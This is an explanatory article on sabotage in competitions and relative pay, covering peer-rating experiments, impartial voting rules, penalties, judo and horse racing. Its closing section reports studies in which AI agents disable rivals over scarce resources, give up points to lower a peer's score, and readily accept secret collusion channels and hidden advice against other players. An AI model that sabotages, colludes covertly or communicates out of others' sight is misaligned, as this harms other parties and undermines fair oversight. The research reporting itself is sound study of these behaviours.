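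The contest was expensive even with the supervisor as judge. Each group of eight produced about 9.4 more good envelopes than under the piece rate and earned about $34.40 more, including the bonus. An employer would gain only if a good envelope was worth at least $3.67.

### Judging art

Rivals also mark each other down when they judge creative work. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) used an art contest to imitate scientific publishing. The 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round, everyone scored three other people's images from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them, and the exhibitions displayed the images with high scores. Some artists earned a fixed sum for each displayed image. Others shared the reward with all the successful artists, so each rival's success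 left them with less.

In The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, Balietti reports that when artists had to share the reward, many reviewers deliberately marked down images competing for the same exhibition as their own, and reviewers agreed with each other less. Hiding the artists' names did not prevent this, because reviewers only needed to know which images were competing with theirs.

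The researchers also asked 620 people outside the experiment to rate the images. By these ratings, competing reviewers rejected many more good images, while reviewers who were not competing accepted more poor ones. Competition also made the images more varied and innovative. An organiser might therefore want to keep artists competing but have somebody else judge them.

### Rating T-shirt designs

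Sabotage is harder to detect outside the laboratory because a person who gives a design zero stars may simply dislike it. Riedl and colleagues addressed this problem in a study of Threadless, the T-shirt design website, using data on 74,525 designers and 154,086 entries from 2001 to 2011. They compared the ratings each designer gave with and without an entry in the contest, to account for people who are always harsh. They also compared entrants' and non-entrants' ratings of the same design, to account for designs that deserve a low score.

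The slight leniency of the average entrant conceals a large difference between skilled and unskilled designers. Riedl and colleagues measured skill by the average rating, in stars, of a person's earlier designs. They estimated that entering a contest changes the chance of giving a design zero stars by

−7.1 + 1.2 × rater's skill + 1.9 × target's skill

percentage points. The formula gives the following results for designers who average one star and three stars:

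| Rater | Target averages one star | Target averages three stars |
|---|---|---|
| Averages one star | −4.0 | −0.2 |
| Averages three stars | −1.6 | +2.2 |

Only skilled designers rating other skilled designers become harsher. The increase in harshness reaches about six percentage points among the very best, although few designers were rated that highly.

Less skilled designers mostly promoted themselves. Nearly everyone who rated their own design gave it five stars, but skilled designers were somewhat less likely to do so. Part of the reason is that a five-star rating adds three stars to a design that deserves two, but only one to a design that deserves four. A zero-star rating takes four stars from a rival's design that deserves four, but only two from one that deserves two. So more skilled designers gain less from praising themselves, and a low rating does the most damage to their strongest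 rivals.

Two changes to the website's rules suggest that these ratings were strategic. In 2005, Threadless raised the prize from $500 to $1,000 and announced this on the day it took effect. Over the next six months, entrants became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give zero stars, relative to non-entrants, even though non-entrants' ratings suggest that the designs had improved. That year, Threadless also began to drop designs that averaged less than 1.5 stars after 100 ratings. Designers responded by rating their own work earlier, which pride alone would not explain.

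Riedl and colleagues estimate that sabotage changed the top-rated design in 12% of contests, and in 25% of close contests. Self-promotion changed it in only 1.4% of contests, perhaps because almost everyone did it. The effect on prizes is less certain, because the company chose several winners each week from the highest-rated designs.

Sabotage also affected who kept competing. When a design received one standard deviation more sabotage than average, designers in the least skilled fifth were about 16% less likely to enter the next contest, while those in the most skilled fifth were about 12% more likely. Riedl and colleagues suggest that skilled designers take sabotage as a sign that others see them as serious competitors. They conclude that an online community may benefit from allowing some strategic rating. But the researchers had to estimate how much sabotage each design received. The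 result also comes from a hobby that people could leave at any time, and sabotage may be less motivating to employees whose salaries depend on the ratings.

### Outside judges

The most complete way to remove the selfish motive for false ratings is to use judges who gain nothing from the result, such as specialists, customers or, in some contests, AI models. The vegetable packers in India valued such a judge, since almost all of them preferred the larger prize gap when an expert rated their work.

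But envelopes and tomatoes are easy to inspect. An outsider may not know which employee calmed an angry client or quietly corrected a colleague's mistakes. In the contest model, a judge's errors act as additional luck. Suppose an outside judge in the worked example makes errors as large as the luck that already affects each contestant's output. A unit of lead then adds 0.035 to the chance of winning instead of 0.05. With a prize gap of 120, effort falls from 6 to about 4.2. A contestant whose work is really 5 units better wins 67% of the time instead of 73%.

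The organiser could restore effort to 6 by widening the gap to about 170. This would be safe if false ratings were the only way to sabotage a rival, because contestants would no longer have ratings to falsify. If they could also damage each other's work, a wider gap would encourage that too. It also wouldn't help the judge identify the better contestant.

Supervisors usually know more than outsiders, but they may have favourites. *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* reports an experiment on peer evaluations in which people had no say over their own share of a bonus. These evaluations worked well when a formula turned them directly into payments, but when managers could decide how to use them, the managers' biases offset the benefit.

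Contestants may also spend time lobbying a supervisor, either by advertising their own achievements or by spreading doubts about a colleague, which is another form of sabotage. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called such lobbying "influence activities" in 1988. Carpenter and colleagues note that these activities can lead a firm to recruit from outside instead of promoting its own staff. An organiser can limit lobbying by choosing judges whom the contestants don't know or can't reach, but those judges will probably know less about the work.

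### Judges from another contest

Some organisers can find judges who know the work but are competing for a different prize. A company might ask its engineers in one city to judge those in another, with a separate prize for each city. The engineers would understand the work, and marking someone down would not help them win their own prize.

The art experiment supports this idea, since the conflict of interest arose when the reviewer and the artist had chosen the same exhibition. Threadless also had many suitable judges every week in the designers who had not entered that week's contest. They cast about four fifths of the ratings in Riedl and colleagues' data.

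It doesn't matter much if one city's judges are stricter than the other's, because everyone competing for the same prize faces the same judges. Favours are a greater risk. If two groups judge each other, an engineer in one can offer an engineer in the other a high mark in return for the same. With three groups, the organiser can have A judge B, B judge C, and C judge A, so that no two people can judge each other. Using judges from another group also works less well if they expect to compete later with the people they are judging, for example for a post at head office.

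### Votes that cannot help the voter

When everyone who can judge the work wants the same prize, an organiser can use an impartial mechanism, a rule for choosing winners by peer vote in which nobody's vote can change their own chance of winning. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proposed dividing the contestants into groups at random and counting only votes for people in other groups.

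Suppose six people compete for two equal prizes, and each votes for the two others who did the best work. After the vote, the organiser draws lots to put Ana, Ben and Dev in one group and Carla, Eva and Finn in the other. Each group's votes then determine one winner from the other group.

| Contestant | Votes for | All votes received | Votes from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Carla | 5 | 3 |
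| Ben | Ana, Carla | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | Ana, Eva | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | Ana, Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Eva | Ana, Dev | 1 | 1 |
| Finn | Ana, Ben | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary count, Ana and Ben would win. Carla could tie with Ben by withdrawing her vote for him, so she has a reason to pretend his work is poor. Under the divided vote, Ana and Carla win. Carla helps choose between Ana, Ben and Dev, who cannot win the prize reserved for her group, so she gains nothing by marking Ben down.

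The drawback is that Ben loses a prize he would have won in an honest ordinary vote. The winners have 7 votes between them, whereas Ana and Ben have 8. This division is slightly unlucky, because the winners average 7.4 votes, or 93% of the maximum, over all ten ways of dividing these six people into two groups of three.

### What impartiality costs

The division has to be random. If the organiser always used the same groups, all the votes might be between members of the same group, and the rule would ignore them. Alon and colleagues proved that every impartial rule that selects a fixed number of people, but not everyone, has a similar weakness if it doesn't use randomness. It will sometimes select only people without votes even though somebody has received one.

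To prove this, suppose such a rule always selected anyone who was the only person with votes. When nobody votes, the rule must leave someone out, whom we can call Zoe. If each of the other n − 1 contestants either votes only for Zoe or doesn't vote, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible patterns of votes, which is an even number. Zoe must be selected in every pattern except the one with no votes, so she is selected an odd number of times. Each other person's selection cannot depend on their own vote, so the patterns in which that person is selected come in pairs that differ only in that vote. Everyone except Zoe is therefore selected an even number of times, which makes the total number of selections odd. But the rule selects the same number of people in each of an even number of patterns, so the total must be even. This contradiction shows that no such rule can exist.

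An organiser can partly avoid this problem by leaving some prizes unawarded. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) describes a non-random rule for choosing up to k of n people. In suitable cases, the rule guarantees k/(2n) of the best possible vote total, which is a quarter when 100 people compete for 50 places.

Randomly dividing people into two groups also guarantees at least a quarter of the best possible total, on average over the draw, for any number of prizes. The reason is easiest to see with one prize, when the organiser picks at random which group the winner will come from. The person with the most votes has an even chance of being in that group. If so, on average half of their votes come from the other group and count. The result is close to a quarter only when a single person has voted. Fischer and Klimm (2013) showed in *Optimal Impartial Selection* that the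 guarantee rises to 37.5% if the leader has two votes, 44% with ten and 48% with a hundred.

Fischer and Klimm also found a better rule for a single prize. The organiser calls the contestants in random order and keeps one provisional winner. For each newcomer, the organiser counts the votes from everyone called earlier except the provisional winner. The newcomer takes over if this total is at least as high as the provisional winner's was on taking the lead. The vote of the person who lost the lead then counts too. A vote therefore counts only after the voter can no longer win.

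Under this rule, the winner has, on average, at least half as many votes as the leader, and no impartial rule can guarantee more in every case. To see why, suppose that only two people vote, each for the other. At least one of them, say Ana, has no more than an even chance of winning. If Ana withdraws her vote, her chance of winning must stay the same because the rule is impartial. She is now the only person who has received a vote, but she still loses at least half the time.

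These guarantees describe the worst case, and the loss is smaller when people cast more votes. If everybody must vote for exactly one person, the random-order rule guarantees two thirds of the leader's votes, according to *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023). In *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014), Bousquet, Norin and Vetta showed that when the leader has many votes, the random-order rule's guarantee approaches three quarters of them, and a different impartial rule can guarantee close to all of them.

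When there are many prizes, the organiser can use more groups and so count more of the votes. With 27 prizes, for example, Alon and colleagues' method would use three groups and choose nine winners from each, counting only the votes of the other two groups. They suggest that academic conferences could select papers this way, since reviewers often submit papers of their own.

### Spite, deals and careless votes

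Impartial mechanisms rely on people caring mainly about winning. Someone who dislikes Ben can still vote against him, and the envelope experiment suggests that competition alone may provoke this. When the supervisor alone decided the bonus, participants had nothing to gain by underrating each other. They still credited rivals with almost one good envelope fewer than the postal worker did. This shortfall was nearly half as large as the one in the groups where their ratings counted. The evidence is weak because a difference of this size could be due to chance. But participants in the piece-rate groups did not underrate each other and were, if anything, generous.

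Two voters can also make a deal. In the example with six contestants, suppose Ben votes for Eva instead of Carla, and Eva votes for Ben instead of Ana. Eva then beats Carla by two votes to one, and Ben beats Ana by three to two, whereas Carla and Ana would have won if Ben and Eva had voted honestly. The organiser can make such deals less reliable by drawing the groups only after everyone has voted, as in this example, because a deal achieves nothing if both people end up in the same group. But Ben and Eva would still have a 60% chance of being in different groups.

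A voting rule that never lets two people both gain from a deal must give up almost all the information in the votes. Alon and colleagues proved that when such a rule picks k winners from n contestants, it can guarantee no more than k/(n − 1) of the highest combined vote total of any k contestants. With one prize and 100 contestants, that is 1/99 of the leader's votes, compared with 1/100 for drawing a name at random.

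Impartiality also leaves people with no selfish reason to judge carefully, since their votes cannot affect their own prospects. The US National Science Foundation tried to address this in a programme where grant applicants reviewed each other's proposals. An applicant's chance of funding depended partly on how closely their reviews matched other reviews of the same proposals. As Fischer and Klimm point out, this deliberately gives up impartiality, and it is debatable whether it provides the right incentives. It gives applicants a reason to read the proposals, but also a reason to guess what the other reviewers will think and to hide their own opinion if it differs, for example when they alone see the merit of an unusual proposal.

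## Do penalties, monitoring and separation work?

Outside judges and impartial votes stop contestants from gaining by giving false ratings, but they can still damage each other's work. An organiser can discourage this through penalties, closer supervision or physical distance. Unlike a smaller prize gap, these measures need not weaken the incentive to work.

Suppose s units of sabotage in the worked example cost the saboteur 5s² instead of s². The prize gap stays at 120, so effort stays at 6. Another unit of sabotage still adds 6 to the expected prize, but its marginal cost is now 10s, so each contestant stops at 0.6 units.

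| | Gap of 120 | Gap of 40 | Gap of 120, costlier sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Sabotage | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average output | 3 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Net surplus | −9 | 3 | 12.6 |

The surplus of 12.6 assumes that the deterrent causes a real loss, such as time spent getting past a locked door. If the deterrent is a fine, the organiser receives the money and the surplus is about 14, before subtracting the expense of catching saboteurs.

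### The chance of getting caught

For contestants who care only about their average earnings, the deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. In the worked example, a penalty of 6 per unit stops all sabotage if the organiser detects every unit, but an organiser who detects only one unit in ten would have to charge 60 for each unit detected.

In practice, the chance of detection may matter more than the size of the penalty. *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank-Order Tournaments* (Stowe and Gilpatric, 2010) cites an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which contestants responded more to changes in the chance of an audit than to changes in the penalty. It also cites a field study by Nagin and colleagues in which many, but not all, telemarketing workers cheated more when the expected penalty was lower. Both studies concern people who inflate their own results, so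 they are only indirect evidence about sabotage.

### A free offence in judo

A rule change in judo offers more direct evidence. Referees give a penalty called a shido for acts such as bending back an opponent's finger, kicking away their grip or fighting too defensively. Until the end of 2008, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent a koka, the lowest score. The International Judo Federation then abolished the koka, so a first shido became only a warning. The penalties for further offences stayed the same, and a fighter still lost the fight on the fourth.

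*Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) compared the last world championships under the old rule with the first under the new one.

| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | 867 | 555 |
| Fighters with no offence | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with one offence | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average offences per fighter in each fight | 0.46 | 0.99 |
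| Average time to first offence, if any | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights decided by penalties | 10.6% | 17.3% |

The new rule removed the penalty for only the first offence, yet the share of fighters who committed two or more tripled. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters in difficulty committed their unpunished offence early and then committed more as the fight went on. Stronger and weaker fighters responded to the rule to a similar extent.

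Other differences between the two championships could have affected the results. Balafoutas and colleagues found that offences had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so an existing upward trend does not explain the increase. In 2009, fewer losing fighters also got a second chance to compete for bronze. When the researchers applied the same restriction to the 2007 data, their results barely changed.

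Two further explanations are harder to rule out. Abolishing the koka also removed the reward for small successful attacks, which may have made fighters more defensive. Referees may also have given a first shido more readily once it was only a warning, so recorded offences could have risen even if fighters behaved as before. The increase is large and in the expected direction, but the lighter penalty for a first offence may not explain all of it.

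Judo is also unusually easy to police, because three referees watch two competitors. Similar penalties would deter less sabotage in an office where most of it goes unnoticed.

### Who gets a disqualified winner's prize?

Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that the harshest penalty available in many contests is to take back the prize. Curry and Mongrain (2009), in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, studied how an organiser can use prizes to reduce the cost of monitoring. They modelled cheating in general, but the same reasoning applies to sabotage. If a cheating winner's prize goes to the best contestant who did not cheat, everyone has a reason not to cheat, because a cheater may lose the chance to inherit it.

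Suppose Ana and Ben are evenly matched, and each can choose to do 3 units of damage to the other, which raises the saboteur's chance of winning by 0.15. Sabotage takes no effort. The organiser checks each of them independently with the same probability, and a check always exposes a saboteur. The only penalty is losing the winner's prize. The table shows how likely a check must be for Ben to do best by not sabotaging Ana.

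| If Ana wins and the organiser disqualifies her | Ana is clean | Ana sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody receives the prize | 23% | 30% |
| Ben receives the prize, unless he is disqualified too | 23% | 20% |

If Ana stays clean, Ben can raise his chance of winning from 50% to 65% by sabotaging her. A 23% chance of a check cancels this gain. If Ana sabotages Ben and a prize she forfeits goes to nobody, he has only a 35% chance of winning by staying clean, so deterring him takes a 30% chance of a check. Between 23% and 30%, both may stay clean, but both may also sabotage because each expects the other to. If a forfeited prize goes to the other competitor instead, a 23% chance of a check is enough to deter Ben, whatever he expects Ana to do.

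Checking the loser does not deter sabotage in this example, because the loser has no prize to forfeit. Curry and Mongrain find that an organiser can save money by monitoring the winner more than the loser, and by giving prizes to those who do not win. Such prizes give everyone something to lose. If Ana and Ben each also had a payment of 60 to forfeit, and the prize gap were 120, a 13% chance of a check would be enough to deter sabotage.

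Deferred pay can have a similar effect. Wu (2019) proposes that athletes pay part of their earnings into a fund and get the money back well after they retire, provided they have never been caught doping. Athletes near the end of their careers have little to fear from a ban, but they could still lose this money.

The organiser can also decide whom to audit based on who is ahead before the contest ends. The trailing contestant often has more reason to cheat and less to lose from disqualification. Stowe and Gilpatric show that auditing the trailing contestant more often than the leader can therefore be cheaper. They also find that when an organiser cannot afford enough audits to stop all cheating, it is better to audit both contestants or neither than to select each one separately at random.

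If a disqualified winner's prize passes to the runner-up, the runner-up has a reason to report real sabotage, but also to accuse an innocent winner. False accusations could become another form of sabotage, so the organiser needs reliable evidence before disqualifying anyone.

### Keeping rivals apart

An organiser can make sabotage harder without identifying saboteurs. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Lazear proposed in 1989 that firms should separate competing employees, since people at different sites find it harder to interfere with each other's work. AT&T may have benefited from this separation when it chose presidents from its subsidiaries.

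But people who work apart also find it harder to share equipment, teach each other and notice mistakes. In the worked example, separation that stopped all sabotage would raise the surplus per contestant from −9 to 18. Since a unit of output is worth 6, separation would be worthwhile unless working side by side added more than 4.5 units to each person's output. If the organiser had already narrowed the prize gap to 40, the surplus before separation would be 3. Separation would then let the organiser restore the gap to 120 and raise the surplus to 18, which would be worthwhile unless working side by side added more than 2.5 units per person.

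A contest may already have discouraged much of this cooperation. In the Australian survey, employees competing for larger promotion prizes were less willing to lend each other tools, so separating them might lose little cooperation. Separation is most attractive when each person can do the whole job alone, as sales staff in different regions often can. It helps less if rivals can still spread rumours about each other or rate each other's work.

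### Screening out saboteurs

A firm might try to recruit only people who are reluctant to harm colleagues. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that guilt makes people less willing to sabotage others, while envy makes them more willing because harming a successful rival relieves the envy. But employers cannot easily observe these feelings, and interviews and personality tests help only to a limited extent. Aggressive applicants also have no reason to avoid a firm designed for cooperative ones.

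Lazear called aggressive workers hawks and cooperative ones doves. *Treatment of Hawks and Doves* (Tachibanaki and Takeuchi, 2004) modelled competition between them, assuming that hawks find sabotage easier than work and doves the reverse. If each type finds its easier activity half as hard as the other, and the prize gap leads everyone to do 6 units of the harder activity, they do 12 units of the easier one.

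| Contestants | Average output |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 6 each |
| A hawk and a dove | 0 each |
| Two hawks | −6 each |

When a hawk competes with a dove, the hawk's 12 units of sabotage cancel the dove's 12 units of work, and the dove's 6 units of sabotage cancel the hawk's 6 units of work. Sorting existing staff into separate groups would not by itself raise total output, because the doves' gain would equal the hawks' loss. But the firm could then keep a wide prize gap for the doves and use a narrow gap or absolute pay for the hawks. The exact cancellation depends on assuming that the two types are mirror images.

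Such sorting would require a reliable test. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi used survey answers from 1,861 white-collar employees in Japan to score how hawkish each person was. Younger employees, men and the better paid scored higher, but age, sex, pay and industry together explained only 16% of the variation. The score is also questionable because it gave the most weight to expecting promotion, and an ambitious employee is not necessarily willing to harm a colleague.

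Screening may be particularly hard near the top of an organisation. Amegashie describes Lazear's argument that if people win promotion by beating colleagues, hawks (aggressive, uncooperative workers) will come to dominate senior posts. If so, paying senior managers for their own output may be safer than ranking them.

### Handicaps can increase sabotage

An organiser may give the stronger contestant a handicap because neither side has much reason to work when one is far ahead. But a closer contest also makes sabotage more rewarding. Suppose one person in the worked example has a natural advantage of 8 units. An extra unit of lead then raises the chance of winning by only about 0.03, so each contestant chooses about 3.6 units of effort and 1.8 of sabotage. A handicap that removes the advantage raises these to 6 and 3. Without sabotage, the extra effort would increase the surplus per contestant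 from about 15 to 18, not counting the output from the natural advantage, but with sabotage the surplus falls from about 1 to −9.

The organiser could avoid this loss by narrowing the prize gap to about 73 when introducing the handicap. Effort and sabotage would then stay the same, and the weaker contestant would have a fair chance of winning.

*The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action* (Brown and Chowdhury, 2016) examined 19,635 British horse races from 2011 and 2012. About 60% were handicaps, in which better horses carried extra weight. This made races less predictable. Favourites won 27.5% of handicaps, compared with 41.4% of other races. Stewards found 0.68% of competitors in handicaps guilty of interfering with another horse, compared with 0.46% in other races. After accounting for differences such as race length and prize money, the paper estimated that the odds of interference were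 57% higher in handicaps.

When the same jockeys rode in both kinds of race, they still interfered more in handicaps, though the difference was smaller than in the overall comparison. Interference was also more common in races expected to be close based on the betting odds, whether or not they were handicaps. Rosenberg also found more interference in handicaps among British races from 2019.

But these figures may overstate deliberate sabotage. Brown and Chowdhury excluded cases that the stewards considered accidental, but their example of a typical guilty verdict concerns a jockey whose horse drifted to the right through careless riding. Horses probably run closer together in handicaps, which would cause more careless collisions. Stewards may also watch close races more carefully, as Brown and Chowdhury acknowledge.

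Penalties in racing also seem to let saboteurs keep much of what they gain. Horses whose jockeys were found guilty finished an average of 1.43 places higher than their odds predicted. Stewards rarely changed the result and usually suspended the jockey instead. The jockey in the example was suspended for two days but kept first place.

*The Lifecycle of Affirmative Action Policies and Its Effect on Effort* (Chowdhury, Danilov and Kocher, 2023) found the opposite effect in a laboratory experiment that paired students who were good at arithmetic with weaker ones. Each student could black out the other's screen for nine seconds by giving up three seconds of their own time. The experiment tested a 12-point handicap for the stronger student and a 12-point head start for the weaker one.

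| Policy at the start of the contest | Average sabotage, in seconds per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6 |
| Head start | 11.4 |
| Handicap | 6.4 |

Sabotage increased after either policy was removed. Introducing one midway did not produce the increase that the contest model predicts. Perhaps students in very uneven pairs sabotaged each other out of frustration, a motive the model leaves out. An organiser therefore cannot assume that a handicap will increase sabotage, but should watch for it when contestants can easily interfere with each other.

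### Sabotage that is hard to prove

Penalties may lead people to choose sabotage that is harder to detect. Amegashie relates a magazine editor's story about a friend who was promoted after breaking into the office messaging system and tampering with colleagues' appointment calendars. Computer records could expose such tampering, but withholding useful information from colleagues leaves no trace.

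When one method of sabotage is banned, how much contestants switch to another depends on what limits their sabotage. Suppose contestants in the worked example can use a visible or a hidden method, and the cost depends on the total amount of sabotage across both. If the methods are equally effective, banning the visible one doesn't reduce the damage, because each contestant switches to 3 units of hidden sabotage. If the hidden method is half as effective, each contestant chooses 1.5 units of it, and the damage falls from 3 to 0.75. A penalty can therefore be useful even if contestants respond by switching methods.

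No study appears to have directly tested whether penalizing visible sabotage increases hidden sabotage. People use methods that are hard to prove, such as withholding help in the Australian survey and underrating quality in the envelope experiment, but neither study examined a change in penalties.

Closer supervision may discourage people even from withholding help, as it seemed to in the Australian survey. Where supervisors cannot see who helps, a team bonus may work better than a penalty, because it rewards helping without requiring proof that a colleague refused to help.

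## Do AI agents damage their rivals when they compete?

The remedies described so far come from studies of people. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions, can also damage each other's work when they share a market or a computer system. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and follow written instructions. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, such agents harmed others or conspired against them, but often for reasons that had little to do with ranking.

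Ranking matters when an AI agent's reward rises as its rivals do worse. As with relative pay for workers, the reward can be the agent's own result minus λ times a rival's. When λ is 1, the two agents are pure rivals. When it is 0, each agent is rewarded only for its own result, and when it is −1, each is rewarded for their combined result.

Scarcity can lead to sabotage even when λ is zero. Suppose two agents can each collect up to 10 apples a minute and earn a point per apple. If 20 apples grow each minute, an agent gains nothing by disabling the other. If only 12 grow, each agent collects about 6, and an agent that disables the other for a minute can collect 10. The attack raises the attacker's score as long as the time it takes would have yielded fewer than 4 apples.

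Agents may also have incompatible instructions. If one has to paint a wall blue and the other has to paint it red, each can finish only by undoing the other's work. Rewarding agents for their absolute performance instead of their rank would not end this conflict, or the one over apples. Somebody would have to choose the colour, and divide the apples or grow more.

It also matters whether agents learned to do harm or only responded to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeats a task many times, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. In most experiments with language models, researchers instead give written instructions to a model that is already trained. The points it wins don't change the model, so its behaviour depends on the prompt and its earlier training.

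### Fighting over scarce resources

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a game called Gathering, in which two agents learned to collect apples for a point each. An agent could also fire a beam at the other. Enough hits removed the target from the game for a while, but hits earned no points. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire much more often when apples were scarce. This was sabotage under absolute reward, since neither agent's reward depended directly on the other's score.

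Agents competing for a scarce resource can also harm each other without meaning to. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), language-model agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with up to 30 requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This was not sabotage, because the agents harmed each other only as a side effect of pushing their own jobs.

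In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) let agents sabotage each other for a small amount of energy. The five agents ran on small language models, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each agent used energy whenever it produced text, and shut down if it ran out. On each of 30 simulated days, it could try to earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering an exam question. Agents who answered the same question correctly split the reward. In one version of the experiment, an agent could instead spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone.

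Only one of the five models did this, four times in about 50 decisions. All four cases came from the competitive setting, and they had no clear effect on which agents survived.

This is weak evidence that language models avoid sabotage, because they had almost nothing to gain from it. In the competitive setting, each agent's instruction was to "maximize your own energy", not to finish ahead of the others. Destroying a question worth 500 units to a rival used up 10 of the saboteur's own units and its only action that day. Even an instruction to beat the others might have changed little. If an agent cared only about its lead over the average of its four rivals, taking 500 units from one of them would have added 125 to that lead, minus the 10 it used, while answering the question correctly could have added 500.

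Before each decision, every agent also recommended an action to each of the others. In the competitive setting, agents more often recommended the same question to several rivals while choosing a different one for themselves. Rivals who followed this advice would have had to split one reward, leaving the other questions free. As Hansen and colleagues point out, such a recommendation isn't always irrational, so it doesn't prove an intention to harm.

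The researchers tested scarcity separately by halving the number of questions from 12 to 6 a day. In the competitive setting, cases of several agents choosing the same question rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run. But agents could not sabotage questions in this test, so it cannot show whether scarcity makes language models more destructive, as it did the agents in Gathering.

A third instruction, to maximise the total energy of all the agents, had a clearer effect. Agents began giving energy to others that had shut down, which they never did in the main competitive version. Much of this help was wasteful, because most of the donations went to the two largest models, which used far more energy than they earned. Some donors then ran out of energy themselves, and no agent earned as much as it spent.

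### Giving up points to hold back a peer

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would sacrifice points to reduce another model's score. Eight models each chose between four ways of allocating points to themselves and a peer. The researchers then told the model whether it was ahead or behind and whether the margin was small or large, and let it choose again. Finally, they revealed a choice that the peer had supposedly made and let the model change its own choice once more. They ran 896 of these conversations for each of three sets of payoffs.

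One set appears below. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, gives the weight on the peer's result at which each option is best.

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer | Best if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

A model maximizing only its own points would choose A. With these payoffs, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved from moderate choices to ones that imposed heavy losses on the peer, even when this lowered its own score. In another conversation, a Qwen model from Alibaba saw the peer make an aggressive choice and then gave up four points to lower the peer's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B.

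Choosing B is harder to interpret. The model loses 1 point and the peer loses 6, but B also keeps the model from finishing behind, and a model might choose it for that reason without aiming to harm the peer. Ramamoorthy and colleagues treat the choice inconsistently. With similar payoffs, they describe Mistral Small 3.2 as cooperative for choosing B and citing fairness, but they describe the same choice by Claude and DeepSeek as competitive. One of their scores is meant to show how strongly a model puts itself first, but it rises when the model takes fewer points.

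The models also rated how much they agreed with statements from psychological questionnaires about envy. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" for a lesser model to surpass it. Models can produce such answers by imitating human writing, so their choices of points are better evidence than their questionnaire answers.

Even those choices affected nobody, because the peer's moves were made up. They suggest that some models take a peer's result into account when a prompt encourages comparison, much as the word "rival" made students more destructive in Zhang and Bayer's experiment. They don't show how agents would respond if a real reward depended on rank.

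### Secret alliances

Agents can also harm rivals by colluding against them. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games either a private channel to a partner or secret strategic advice for both partners. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and agents could refuse it. Ten of the twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time.

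The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every standard offer. But when the offer did not mention unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the advice 49% of the time. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were similarly sensitive to wording. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models that had accepted the standard offer accepted at most 16% of the time.

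The goal in the prompt had a less consistent effect. Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but kept the rules and scoring. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the advice fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the channel every time. Seven of the eight models that anyone can download also still accepted every offer.

Both partners had to consent to an alliance, so one model's refusal could protect the other players. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the secret advice. Claude refused, and only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

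Four small models then played with the tools. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, players move closer to elimination when they wrongly challenge a claim or when a rival exposes their bluff. Partners with a private channel promised not to challenge each other, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. They took 30.7% of their opportunities to challenge somebody, down from 97.6%. Protecting a partner this way is collusion. About three quarters of their messages also picked a player to target, but challenging an opponent is a normal move in the game.

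The other game, Cleanup, allowed more direct interference because players could freeze a neighbour for five steps. Players collected apples and had to clean a river to keep the apples growing. Once an alliance had formed, the players outside it almost stopped cleaning and freezing, and their scores barely rose. The allies may have kept these players frozen, which would be sabotage.

The near-universal acceptance of the tools shows that many models will readily take an unfair advantage, but it is weaker evidence that they will damage rivals directly. Liar's Bar rewards players for outlasting others, which is fairly close to rewarding rank. In Cleanup, players also compete for a limited supply of apples.

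### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, runs a longer and more realistic competition. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

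According to TechFeed, three models competed in a round on 24 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents knew their competitors were AI models but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could report misconduct to management, which never intervened.

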